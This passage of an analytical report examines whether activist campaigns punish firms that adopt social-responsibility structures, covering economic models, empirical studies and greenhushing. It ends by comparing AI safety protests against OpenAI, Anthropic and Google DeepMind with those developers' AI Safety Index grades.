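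Softer firms still do worse in the 2016 model. Activists expect to gain more from targeting them, so these firms must improve by more to avoid a campaign. Some risk a campaign instead and improve only enough to make it less likely to succeed. Some very hard firms face no threat and do nothing. Baron also finds that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns because more firms act early to avoid one, so the number of campaigns can be a misleading measure of activists' influence.

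### Competing to avoid a campaign

Rainforest Action Network had an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. It expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it planned to run no more than three at a time. A company can therefore hope that the group will target another firm.

Baron and Diermeier consider two firms and an activist that can press only one. Suppose both have p = 0.6. If neither improves, each has an even chance of losing 0.75, an expected loss of 0.375. If one firm improves a little, the activist turns to the other, which then has reason to improve a little more, and so on. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction for the chance to be left alone. The bidding stops when each has improved by 0.75, because any further improvement would cost more than a campaign. Each firm ends up 0.75 worse off, twice its expected loss if neither had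 improved. The firms are in a prisoners' dilemma, because each firm's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

Baron and Diermeier claim in the working paper that each competing firm improves by more than a campaign would have demanded, but their formulas do not support this. At p = 0.6, competition pushes each firm to h/η = 0.75, whereas a campaign demands (h + r)/η = 1.25. The larger figure includes improvements that a firm would make only in return for the activist's reward. In their 2006 draft they make the weaker claim that the two firms together change more than a single target would, which holds whenever the harm is larger than the reward. At p = 0.6 the two firms improve by 1.5 in total, compared with 1.25 for a single target. At p = 0.3, where the reward exceeds the harm, they improve by 0.43 in total, compared with 0.71.

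The competition also depends on the activist giving firms credit for what they have already done. If it adds its full demand on top of any early improvement, as in the hold-up case, it gains the same from targeting either firm, so improving early does not divert it to the other. Baron and Diermeier write that the competition happens whether or not the activist can promise to spare a firm that improves. That seems right only if the activist prefers to target the firm that has done less. It will have some preference of this kind if improvements bring diminishing returns, but a firm would need to be fairly confident of that before spending money.

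Where activists prefer to target laggards, adopting protects a firm from campaigns, which reverses the worry about responsive firms. Companies may then agree on a shared standard so that none of them has to outdo the others, and so that the industry can set the standard at the level it wants. The American timber industry set up its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which over 90 percent of the industry joined, and Citigroup and three other banks wrote the Equator Principles, a set of standards for financing projects in ecologically sensitive areas.

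There is some evidence that firms improve to keep activists away. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, whom Baron and Diermeier cite, found that American firms cut toxic emissions further than the law required, and cut them more in states with more environmentalists. Those states may also have stricter regulators, and firms may have been trying to please them instead, so the result only suggests that activists were the cause.

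### Paying to look tough

If activists press responsive firms harder, a soft firm gains by hiding that it is soft. Baron and Diermeier model this with two types of firm, hard and soft, where the soft type has the higher p. Either type can act in ways that look hard, such as fighting shareholder resolutions aggressively, suing the environmental regulator or backing lobby groups that oppose climate action. Hard firms would do these things anyway, while a soft firm takes on an extra expense to do them.

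Suppose half of all firms are hard, with p = 0.3, and half are soft, with p = 0.6. A soft firm that reveals itself loses 0.75 in a campaign. If every soft firm imitates the hard ones perfectly, the activist learns nothing from their behaviour and treats every firm as having p = 0.45, so each firm loses 0.41. A soft firm would therefore give up as much as 0.34 to keep imitating. The imitation hurts hard firms, because activists would otherwise have run the campaign for p = 0.3 against them, and they would have lost only 0.21.

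This is the model's closest result to the deterrence effect. A soft firm can imitate a hard one without suing anybody, by never setting up a committee, which saves money. Baron and Diermeier call the general result perverse because the activist's pressure drives sympathetic firms to behave like unsympathetic ones.

The effect weakens when recalcitrant firms make the same changes as responsive ones. In the hold-up case with a trustworthy activist, recalcitrant firms that don't object to improving in advance will do so to avoid a campaign, so the activist cannot tell from the improvement which kind of firm it faces. The same should hold for safety structures. A committee would identify a firm as responsive while few companies have one, but would reveal very little once recalcitrant companies have them too, so early adopters would bear most of the risk.

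The other difficulty is that looking tough did not obviously keep activists away in the 300-firm study. Resistant firms drew the most campaigns, though perhaps partly because they were bigger. In the model, a refusal only costs the activist money. Real activists can gain from one, and Baron and Diermeier note that groups sometimes pick the most combative company in an industry because it may overreact and bring them press coverage. If refusals bring in donors, the activist's gain no longer rises steadily with p, and a soft firm that imitates a hard one may become a more attractive target. Baron's 2016 article nevertheless reports that several empirical studies found activists choosing soft targets, and in his model radical groups go after harder firms than moderate groups do. How much a company gains by looking tough may therefore depend on which activists it expects.

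### Donors, rivals and reputation over time

The main model also takes p as given, although a company's own history shapes what activists believe about it. It has a single activist, so it cannot show what happens when one group's settlement invites another group's demand. In the main case the firm has no competitors, though Baron and Diermeier do discuss what competition would add. The first company in an industry to concede takes on costs that its rivals avoid, which makes conceding more expensive and the campaign against that company milder. The company also has a reason to want activists to press its rivals next. After Citigroup gave in to Rainforest Action Network, the bank's chief executive offered to call the next two banks on the list and urge them to do the same.

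Baron (2009), in *A Positive Theory of Moral Management, Social Pressure, and Corporate Social Performance*, models two competing firms, one run on moral principles and the other on self-interest. Citizens can buy from or own shares in either firm, and can donate to an activist group that presses firms to do more. If citizens cannot tell whether a firm chose its good conduct or an activist forced it, the activist is more likely to target the moral firm, which is the softer target. Better activist groups attract more money, target the self-interested firm and obtain more improvement, while weaker groups target the moral one.

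How much activists punish adopters thus depends partly on what donors can see. A group that gets the same credit for any concession will look for the easiest one to win. If so, a donor who wants activists to press laggards would have to ask how the target behaved before the campaign, and a good scorecard would make that easier to find out.

People playing activists do not always target the soft firm, either. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten firms, from cooperative ones, who offer them expertise. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) included both kinds in an online game about internet privacy. Participants played two advertising firms, one with a basic privacy policy and one with none, and two activist groups. The cooperative group could work with only one firm, and the confrontational group attacked the other, so the firms competed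 for the cooperative group's protection by offering stronger privacy rules.

Players in both activist roles favoured the firm that already had a policy. It won protection with lower offers, and the confrontational activist threatened it with a milder campaign. In the terms of the earlier model, adopting a policy lowered h, which has the opposite effect to raising p. This suggests that ordinary people have a sense of fairness about who deserves pressure. Baron and colleagues designed the game to measure such tendencies, not to test their theory. The players were online participants with no donors to please or press to attract, so the result is better evidence of what the public would think fair than of what professional campaigners do.

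Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, model a firm over three periods. The firm's profit rises with its reputation, but each improvement adds less profit than the one before. In every period, the firm can spend money on reducing a social harm, which tends to improve its reputation, and an activist can spend money on damaging that reputation. A firm with a damaged reputation gains more from each improvement, so it does more to reduce the harm, and the activist campaigns to bring this about.

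The firm would do some good work even without activists, because a good reputation is profitable. Once it faces a campaign, it does more in the first period, which *A Dynamic Model of Corporate Campaigns* describes as self-insurance against reputational harm. If the campaign does damage its reputation, the firm also does more in the second period. Activist pressure therefore leads this firm to build more rather than deterring it, although the campaign still leaves it poorer.

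Whether an activist campaigns against a firm depends on the returns to reputation. Abito and colleagues find that the activist would leave the firm alone if each step up in reputation were worth as much as the last. If each step were worth more than the last, the activist would want to help the firm build its reputation, because a better reputation would lead the firm to do more good.

In this model, early effort can only help the firm, because it adds to the firm's reputation and the activist learns nothing from it about whether the firm will give way. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist does learn about this from early effort, but the effort doesn't add to the firm's reputation. A published responsibility report has both effects, and which is larger probably depends on how many people outside the activist groups hear of it.

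## Have firms dropped, avoided or hidden responsibility structures because of campaigns?

In theory, campaigns can push firms to build more responsibility structures or fewer, so the question has to be answered by looking at what firms have done. Researchers have found some evidence that firms respond to campaigns by saying less about structures such as committees, very little that they close them, and almost none that they decline to set them up, though that last response is also the hardest to detect.

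### Do campaigns put their targets off adopting?

McDonnell and colleagues predicted that companies under more pressure would adopt more responsibility structures. If pressure taught companies that these structures bring trouble, those companies should instead adopt fewer. The researchers tested this on their 300 firms. For each year until a firm adopted, they checked whether it published its first responsibility report or set up its first committee, and how many boycotts and social shareholder proposals it had faced the year before. They controlled for the firm's size, press coverage, reputation, market valuation, industry, responsibility rating and record of conceding.

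Each extra challenge raised the odds of a first report by about 16 percent and the odds of a first committee by about 26 percent. Both increases are from a small base. In an average year, about 1.6 percent of the firms without a report started one, and one more challenge raised that chance to about 1.9 percent. Compared with a similar firm that faced no challenges, a firm that faced five in a year had about twice the odds of starting a report and three times the odds of setting up a committee.

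The result for reports is weaker than the star beside it in the published table suggests. The coefficient is 0.151 with a standard error of 0.080, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. The star depends on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that challenges discourage reports. The two-sided test is the right one here because that possibility is the concern. Even so, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of less than 1 percent in the odds to a rise of 36 percent, so any deterrent effect is probably very small. The result for committees (0.235, with a standard error of 0.107) is significant at the 5 percent level on either test.

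Different kinds of pressure seem to produce different structures. When the researchers analysed committees and reports separately, a boycott raised the odds of a committee by about 65 percent but had no clear effect on reports. A shareholder proposal raised the odds of a report by about 21 percent but had no clear effect on committees. The researchers suggest that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, and a committee helps it talk to activists before a grievance becomes a scandal. They also suggest that proposals make investors see the company as risky, and a report gives investors information to counter that impression. However, proposals did predict committees when the researchers modelled both decisions together.

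Only three firms published a first report in the year after their shareholders asked for one. Those reports may have been concessions rather than defences, but leaving the firms out made little difference to the results.

Firms that already had one structure were also more likely to add the other. A committee doubled the odds of starting a report, and a report multiplied the odds of setting up a committee by almost five. Companies that regretted their first structure would have been unlikely to add a second. A record of conceding did not predict adoption, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Moving from neutral to conceding everything could have cut the odds of a report by nearly half or raised them by 70 percent.

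All of this evidence concerns companies that activists had already pressured. It measures the net effect, so pressure may have deterred a few firms from adopting responsibility structures while leading a larger number to adopt them. It also provides little information about companies that have never faced a campaign but decide against a committee after seeing what happens to a rival that has one.

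### Did adopters close up again?

To measure the effect of adoption on firms, McDonnell and colleagues used their estimates to predict each firm's chance of adopting in each year. They paired every adopter with the non-adopter whose chance that year was closest, which produced 121 pairs, 77 for reports and 44 for committees. They then compared the two firms' scores on the conceding index before and after adoption.

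The table shows the changes from the year before adoption. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Years after adoption | Pairs | Change in non-adopters | Adopters' gain relative to them | Adopters' own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | −0.147 | 0.232 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 100 | −0.113 | 0.154 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 85 | −0.108 | 0.228 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 73 | −0.136 | 0.212 | 0.076 |

In every row, the relative gain is statistically significant, but much of it comes from non-adopters becoming more hostile to proposals. The adopters' own rise in the first year was 0.085, about what it would be if one adopter in twelve moved from neutral to conceding everything and the rest did not change.

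In the matched pairs, the firms that closed up were the ones that had not adopted. For as long as four years, adopters stayed slightly more open than they had been. This does not fit the researchers' untested conjecture, which drew on a 2008 report by the shareholder adviser RiskMetrics, that firms which had opened up were closing again because activists flocked to them. The conjecture could still be true of firms that opened up without adopting anything. The number of pairs also shrinks over time, largely because the data stop in 2009 and many firms adopted late.

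It is unclear why the non-adopters became more hostile. Companies in general may have been turning against proposals, and having a structure may have kept adopters from doing the same. Or the managers who declined to adopt a structure may already have been planning to take a harder line. Matching firms on size, press coverage and past campaigns cannot remove a difference in managers' attitudes that is not yet visible.

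The researchers repeated the comparison using an outside agency's ratings of social responsibility and found no greater improvement among adopters than among non-adopters. Adopters had become easier to pressure but, judging by these ratings, were not behaving any better. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this combination is especially harmful to a firm. If it did harm these firms, it did not lead them to fight proposals harder.

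### What do firms do when activists attack a rival?

The best evidence on companies that have not been attacked themselves comes from Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*. They argue that managers judge their own risk from attacks on other companies in their industry, much as factory managers judge the risk of an environmental inspection from inspections nearby. A manager who sees a rival attacked can expect that doing more for the environment may soften a future attack or persuade activists to go elsewhere, but will also make the company a more attractive target, which they call the "target enhancing" effect.

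They expect the balance to depend on where the company stands in its industry. The public won't believe a sudden change of heart from one of the worst performers, so a company like that gains little protection. A leader already has about as much goodwill as good works can earn, and further effort brings it more attention. Only companies in the middle should gain from doing more.

Their sample was the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, with environmental scores from 0 to 100 for 2001 to 2011. They took attacks from a British consumer group's database of boycott calls, campaign launches and critical reports. For each company, they counted only attacks on other companies in the same industry. They controlled separately for attacks on the company itself, so that any response would reflect companies anticipating an attack rather than repairing the damage from one.

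On average, each additional rival that activists attacked raised a company's score by about 1.7 points two years later. Amer and Bonardi divided each industry into thirds by environmental performance. In the middle third, an attack on at least one rival raised the score by 5.8 points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 9.7). Scores in the top third barely changed (−0.05), and the 1.0-point rise in the bottom third was not distinguishable from zero. Companies in the top third were 4.1 times as likely to be attacked as those in the bottom third, and those in the middle third were 2.2 times as likely.

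This is the closest anyone has come to observing the deterrence effect. The companies whose good environmental records put them most at risk took no further steps after their rivals were attacked. But this could also be because a company near the top of a 100-point scale has less room to rise and has probably already taken the easy steps. The 4.1 figure is also a raw comparison, which doesn't adjust for large companies drawing more attacks whatever their record.

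The differences between the thirds are less certain than the separate results suggest. By my calculation from the published standard errors, the gap between the middle and top thirds is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the middle and bottom thirds is not. The bottom third contained only 50 companies, and its estimate for the third year after an attack is 4.1 points, so these companies may just have been slower to respond.

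The leaders' scores also did not fall. A company that thought its good record was a liability might let it slip, but these companies just did not add to it. Earlier work that Amer and Bonardi cite is consistent with this. Reid and Toffel found that companies did more to regulate themselves after shareholder activists pressed others in their industry, and Sam and Innes found the same after boycotts.

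Testimony from managers is scarce, but Argenti's study of Global Exchange's campaign against Starbucks includes some. According to Amer and Bonardi's account of the study, the managers knew that giving in could mark the company as an "easy target" for later campaigns, but they gave in anyway. Their fear was about conceding to a demand, which is a different decision from setting up a committee.

### Have firms dropped structures?

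None of the firms that adopted a committee or report in the 300-firm study gave it up before the data ended in 2009. That is good evidence that firms did not regret adopting them in the early years, but companies in the sample had published reports for only about four and a half years on average. The researchers also recorded only whether a structure existed, so a committee that met less often or a report that became vaguer each year would still have counted. They might also have missed Nike's pause, if Nike was in the sample.

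Companies have dropped structures under pressure, most visibly their diversity programmes. In 2024 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck ran online campaigns against American companies with such programmes. That June, the retailer Tractor Supply announced that it would abolish its diversity roles, drop its diversity and carbon-emission goals, and stop sending data to the Human Rights Campaign. This gay and transgender rights group scores companies' workplace policies in its Corporate Equality Index. In August Ford also stopped taking part in the index.

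These cases show that a campaign can make a company dismantle a structure quickly, but the mechanism differs from the one this report is about. Global Exchange wanted Starbucks to be more responsible, and the company's image helped the group ask for more. Starbuck wanted the diversity programmes gone, so a company that closed its programme was conceding to him, just as Home Depot conceded to campaigners when it gave up old-growth timber. The same is true of activist hedge funds that object to spending on social responsibility.

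A group that wants companies to build structures can promise not to target those that do, and it has good reason to keep that promise. A group that objects to the structure itself can't make the same promise, so a company can be sure of avoiding its campaigns only by not having the structure. This is a stronger reason not to build than anything in Baron and Diermeier's model, but it applies only to structures with organised opponents.

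The law was also changing. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, which made companies' lawyers nervous about similar programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. Withdrawals after that date are poor evidence of the effect of campaigns, because companies with government contracts had reason to withdraw even if no activist had targeted them.

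Dropping a programme did not end the pressure either. Target ended its diversity goals in January 2025, and Black church leaders called a boycott. In May, Target's chief executive listed the reaction to the decision among the reasons for weak sales. A company that publicly adopts a structure may therefore gain both opponents and supporters and be unable to satisfy both, a problem that a company with no programme does not face.

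A company can also leave the index without ending the policies it measures. It can stop filling in the survey and keep the same benefits for its staff.

### Do firms under attack go quiet?

Companies usually respond to a boycott first by publicizing their good works more. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. They counted the press releases in which each company advertised its good works, such as donations, disaster relief or environmental projects, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They compared each company with one of similar size and reputation that had issued about as many such releases but faced no boycott.

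The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37, while the comparison companies' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.41. After allowing for how many press releases each company issued on other subjects, the boycotted companies' count rose by about 58 percent relative to the others. None of the new releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King conclude that companies use such releases to dilute bad publicity without having to acknowledge the activists' complaint.

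Their data also allow a rough check on whether competitors issue fewer releases after a boycott. For 50 of the boycotts, the researchers chose a comparison company from the same industry. Releases from these competitors fell by 0.24, from 2.10 to 1.86, while those from the main comparison group, drawn from all industries, fell by 0.20. Competitors therefore behaved much like companies further from a boycott, though 50 pairs are too few to reveal a small difference.

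The boycotted companies evidently did not think that publicizing their good conduct had caused the boycott. They may have been wrong, since King and McDonnell later found that such announcements raise the risk of a boycott. However, highly ranked companies that had already made many of these announcements were less likely to respond with more. Among companies with ten earlier releases, nearly 70 percent of those outside Fortune's ranking would be expected to issue at least four after a boycott, compared with a little over 50 percent of the most admired.

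McDonnell and King call this "buffering" and think these companies' executives felt insured by their earlier work. But the press release numbers would be the same if the executives instead feared that more boasting would invite a charge of hypocrisy.

More advertising also doesn't mean more candour. A company could issue more releases about its charity work while removing awkward findings from its annual report, and it would still count as communicating more in this study. Shareholder pressure seems better at increasing candour. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan found in 2021 that environmental shareholder activism led companies to disclose more about their exposure to climate risks, especially when large long-term investors were behind it. Investors also valued the companies more highly after they disclosed. That is close to the opposite of deterrence, but the companies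 were giving these shareholders the disclosure they had asked for.

The clearest evidence of silence comes from Carlos and Lewis (2017), whose *Strategic Silence* examines why some companies did not publicise their place on the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that score well on environmental and social measures. Carlos and Lewis interpret the silence as a way to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. A company that advertises its place on the list gives critics a standard to hold it to, and one with a strong reputation has more to lose if they catch it falling short.

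These companies had done whatever earned them the listing and had kept their place on it, so the study is evidence of hiding and gives no reason to think that they did less. Some of them may even have valued the work for its own sake, or for its effect on their investors and staff, since they were forgoing the publicity.

*Greenhushing* means deliberately saying too little about real environmental achievements. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), a working paper, compares what 1,512 companies around the world did internally from 2003 to 2022 with how much they communicated. It finds that companies that did more also reported more, up to a point, but the most active reported less. Among companies with strong reputations, reporting began to fall at a lower level of activity.

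The paper's model works as follows. Outsiders cannot see whether a company manages its environmental effects well, so they start with a belief s, the probability that it does. The more the company discloses, the more likely outsiders are to scrutinise it. A well-run company passes scrutiny with probability a, and a badly run one with the lower probability af, where f is less than 1. Badly run companies copy the disclosure of well-run ones, so disclosure alone reveals nothing. After scrutiny, outsiders revise their belief to

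- s / (s + f(1 − s)) if the company passes,
- (1 − a)s / ((1 − a)s + (1 − af)(1 − s)) if it fails.

Disclosure also has a cost that rises with its square, so a well-run company's best level of disclosure equals the improvement in reputation it expects from scrutiny. Suppose a is 0.8 and f is 0.5.

| Belief before scrutiny | Belief if it passes | Belief if it fails | Expected belief | Best level of disclosure |
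|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

In the model, disclosure rises and then falls, as in the data. The paper attributes the fall to fear, arguing that the expected harm from failing scrutiny comes to outweigh the benefit. But under its formulas, a well-run company always expects scrutiny to improve its reputation at least a little, even when outsiders' belief in it is 0.90. It discloses less because outsiders already trust it and it has almost nothing to gain. Fear would explain the fall only if the company minded a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 much more than it valued a rise to 0.95, which is plausible but is not in the model.

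So the inverted U is a weaker sign of deterrence than the name "reputational threat" implies. The paper measures reputation, not campaigns, and it lists several other reasons for silence. Small companies may lack the expertise or money to collect the data. Some don't realise that disclosure would help them. Others announce their commitments but leave out results that are good but unimpressive. The paper also cites a World Economic Forum report that nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies kept their science-based emissions targets to themselves, but that figure doesn't show why they did so.

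Companies' silence about their practices can still reduce adoption elsewhere. *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*, an Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability summary of Carlos and Lewis's research, suggests that targeting large firms may be backfiring. In it, Lewis says sustainable practices "really take off" when prominent companies like Walmart adopt them. If those companies adopt a practice but don't say so, others have no example to copy, and the practice could spread more slowly even if no company decides against it. In *Strategic silence* (LSE Business Review, 2018), Carlos and Lewis urge people who monitor companies not to stifle the practices they want to encourage.

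Nobody seems to have measured how much adoption is lost this way. In the 300-firm study, the odds that a company would start a report rose by more than a quarter each year, regardless of what activists did. This looks more like companies copying a practice from each other than hiding it. Committees showed no such trend. Reports are public and easy to imitate, while few competitors would notice a committee. If silence slows the spread of any structure, it is more likely to be one like the committee, which can operate for years without outsiders learning what it does.

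## Which AI developers do safety campaigners target, and why?

Since early 2025, campaigners against the dangers of advanced AI have protested mostly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An outside panel of experts also rates these three highest for safety among large developers. This pattern would be expected if companies that adopt safety structures draw more campaigns. But the three are also among the best-known developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have headquarters in San Francisco that are close enough for protesters to march between.

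Four small groups organised most of the protests. PauseAI wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its members risk arrest by blocking doors. Stop the AI Race asks company heads to promise to pause together. Ban RSI wants a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

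### The campaigns so far

In February 2025, members of Stop AI protested at OpenAI's headquarters. According to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, police arrested three of them for trespassing, and OpenAI did not comment.

PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind that summer was based on the company's own promises. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, voluntarily pledging to test models rigorously, consider the results of outside evaluators where appropriate, and be open about the process, including any government involvement. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) called this an apparent violation of the promises in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published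 on 9 April. Google published the card a week later.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them, nor did it name them in any of its technical reports up to June. PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of one commitment by publishing nearly a month late, and of explicitly violating another by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

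The complaint about lateness is the weaker of the two. Google had labelled the March version experimental and published the card on the day it released a "preview" version, so it could argue that the card came out with the proper release. PauseAI replies that the two versions were essentially the same model. The complaint about governments is harder to dismiss, because Google could have settled it with one sentence.

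PauseAI then held what it called its biggest protest yet outside the company's London office, where it staged a mock courtroom scene (PauseAI, *The Google DeepMind Protest*). Its British members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). One signatory, the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne, wrote that "Big Tech shouldn't be above the commitments they make" (PauseAI UK, 2025). Google's two visible changes, the card and the line about testers, both came in April, after the press coverage but before the protest, so the protest cannot have caused them.

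Two hunger strikes began in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's office and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a much smaller demand. He wanted its head, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other laboratories also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Trazzi ended his strike on medical advice while another striker carried on (The SF Standard, 2025, *Hunger strikers in SF and London*).

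In early 2026, a small crowd at OpenAI chanted against a "robot war" and an AI surveillance state, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Around the same time, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two clashed over the military's use of AI.

Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race, which made his conditional demand of several companies at once. By his count, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. In September the march passed OpenAI and Anthropic and ended at City Hall, where organisers asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports dozens of marchers, and Torrez (2026),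 in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen.

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 set off the most concentrated series of protests. Stop AI members gathered at its headquarters two days earlier (KALW, *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026), and Ban RSI held a rally there on the day of the debut. *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* (UA.News, relaying a Guardian story) reports about three dozen people by 11 o'clock, while *Photos* (Malen, 2026) reports more than 100, so the crowd probably grew. Stop AI then blocked the entrance, and police arrested four people (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026).

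On 23 November a 22-year-old, Elliot Callender, began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic or anyone else met one of them. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) lists an end to training AI and the spending of at least 80 percent of the company's "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty. A much less demanding condition was a warning that "AI might kill everyone". Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reported on 2 December that he was on his tenth day.

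| Date | Target | Tactic | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Stop AI demonstration | Close the company, ban AGI | Three arrests |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | PauseAI protest, then a letter from 60 parliamentarians | Explain who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | No concession reported |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Reichstadter's hunger strike | Stop frontier development | No answer in the first week |
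| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Trazzi's hunger strike | Promise to stop releases if rivals do | He stopped on medical advice |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Demonstration | No AI for war or surveillance | No concession reported |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | March | Promise to pause if all others do | No direct response by July |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | March | Promise to pause if all others do | No concession reported |
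| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | March to City Hall | Pause, and a global treaty | No concession reported |
| 17–19 November 2026 | Anthropic | Stop AI gathering and blockade | Ban AI and recursive self-improvement | Four arrests |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | Ban RSI rally | Ban recursive self-improvement | No concession reported |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic | Callender's hunger strike | Any one of eight conditions | Still fasting on 2 December |

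Hassabis came closer to a concession than any other company head. In January 2026, four months after the strike outside his office, a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Stop the AI Race cites the answer on its website, but Trazzi had asked for a public commitment, and Hassabis gave only an opinion in an interview.

### How much safety structure does each developer have?

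The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI training, regularly grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used published material, such as system cards and benchmark results, and the companies' answers to a survey about matters they don't usually publish, such as whistleblower protection.

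The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, using an absolute standard rather than comparing it with its rivals. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with A worth 4 and F worth 0, and averaged them. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

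The table combines the AI Safety Index scores with the campaign counts from the table above. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives those of xAI and DeepSeek.

| Developer | Rank | Score and grade | Published a full safety framework | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | 7 |
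| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 (C) | Yes | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.01 (C) | Yes | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | Between 0.65 and 2.01 | Yes | 0 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 5 and 6 | Between 0.65 and 2.01 | No | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 0.65 (F) | Yes | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.47 (F) | No | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | Below 0.47 (F) | No | 0 |

The panel graded companies on their models' safety test results as well as their safety structures, and it criticised Anthropic for its military work. xAI failed despite publishing a framework, because the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking test results to release decisions. Some of the graders are also advocates. David Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that raises awareness of AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for regulation.

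Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the purpose of its 2024 AI company safety assessment was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute now describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

It is hard to tell whether the pressure has worked. Meta is the most likely example of success. It received a failing grade in 2024, ranked sixth in December 2025 and had risen to fourth by July 2026, after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. But the institute does not credit its grades with the change, and notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Part of Meta's rise also came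 from xAI, which was graded just as publicly but got worse, falling from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that even the top companies have weakened their pledges to pause, so good grades evidently did not hold them to their commitments.

### Do campaigners target adopters more?

Campaigners targeted four of the five developers that have published a full safety framework and none of the four that have not. The three developers with the best grades also drew the most campaigns, in the same order. If grades and campaigns were unrelated, the same three companies would lead on both only about once in 84 times, so the match is probably not a coincidence. But nine companies are too few for any statistical test to separate the effect of safety structures from those of size, fame, technical lead and location, and the same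 three companies lead on most of these.

Location affects which developers campaigners target. The marches followed routes that people could walk, and xAI appears in the table only because the route in March reached its office. The groups that targeted Google DeepMind in 2025 did so in London. Mistral is in Paris, the Chinese developers are in China, and Meta's headquarters are about 30 miles south of San Francisco. In September 2026 the organisers had another reason to stop at Anthropic, whose office was next to the Dreamforce conference, which had drawn around 43,000 people to the city.

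Publicity also affects which developers campaigners target. Before November 2026, OpenAI had drawn five campaigns, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind three. Anthropic took the lead only when three more campaigns against it began within a week of its flotation. The listing also attracted people with no interest in safety frameworks. About 30 people demonstrated at the Nasdaq building in New York, where, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'*, the organisers' complaints concerned workers, pensions and the wealth of insiders.

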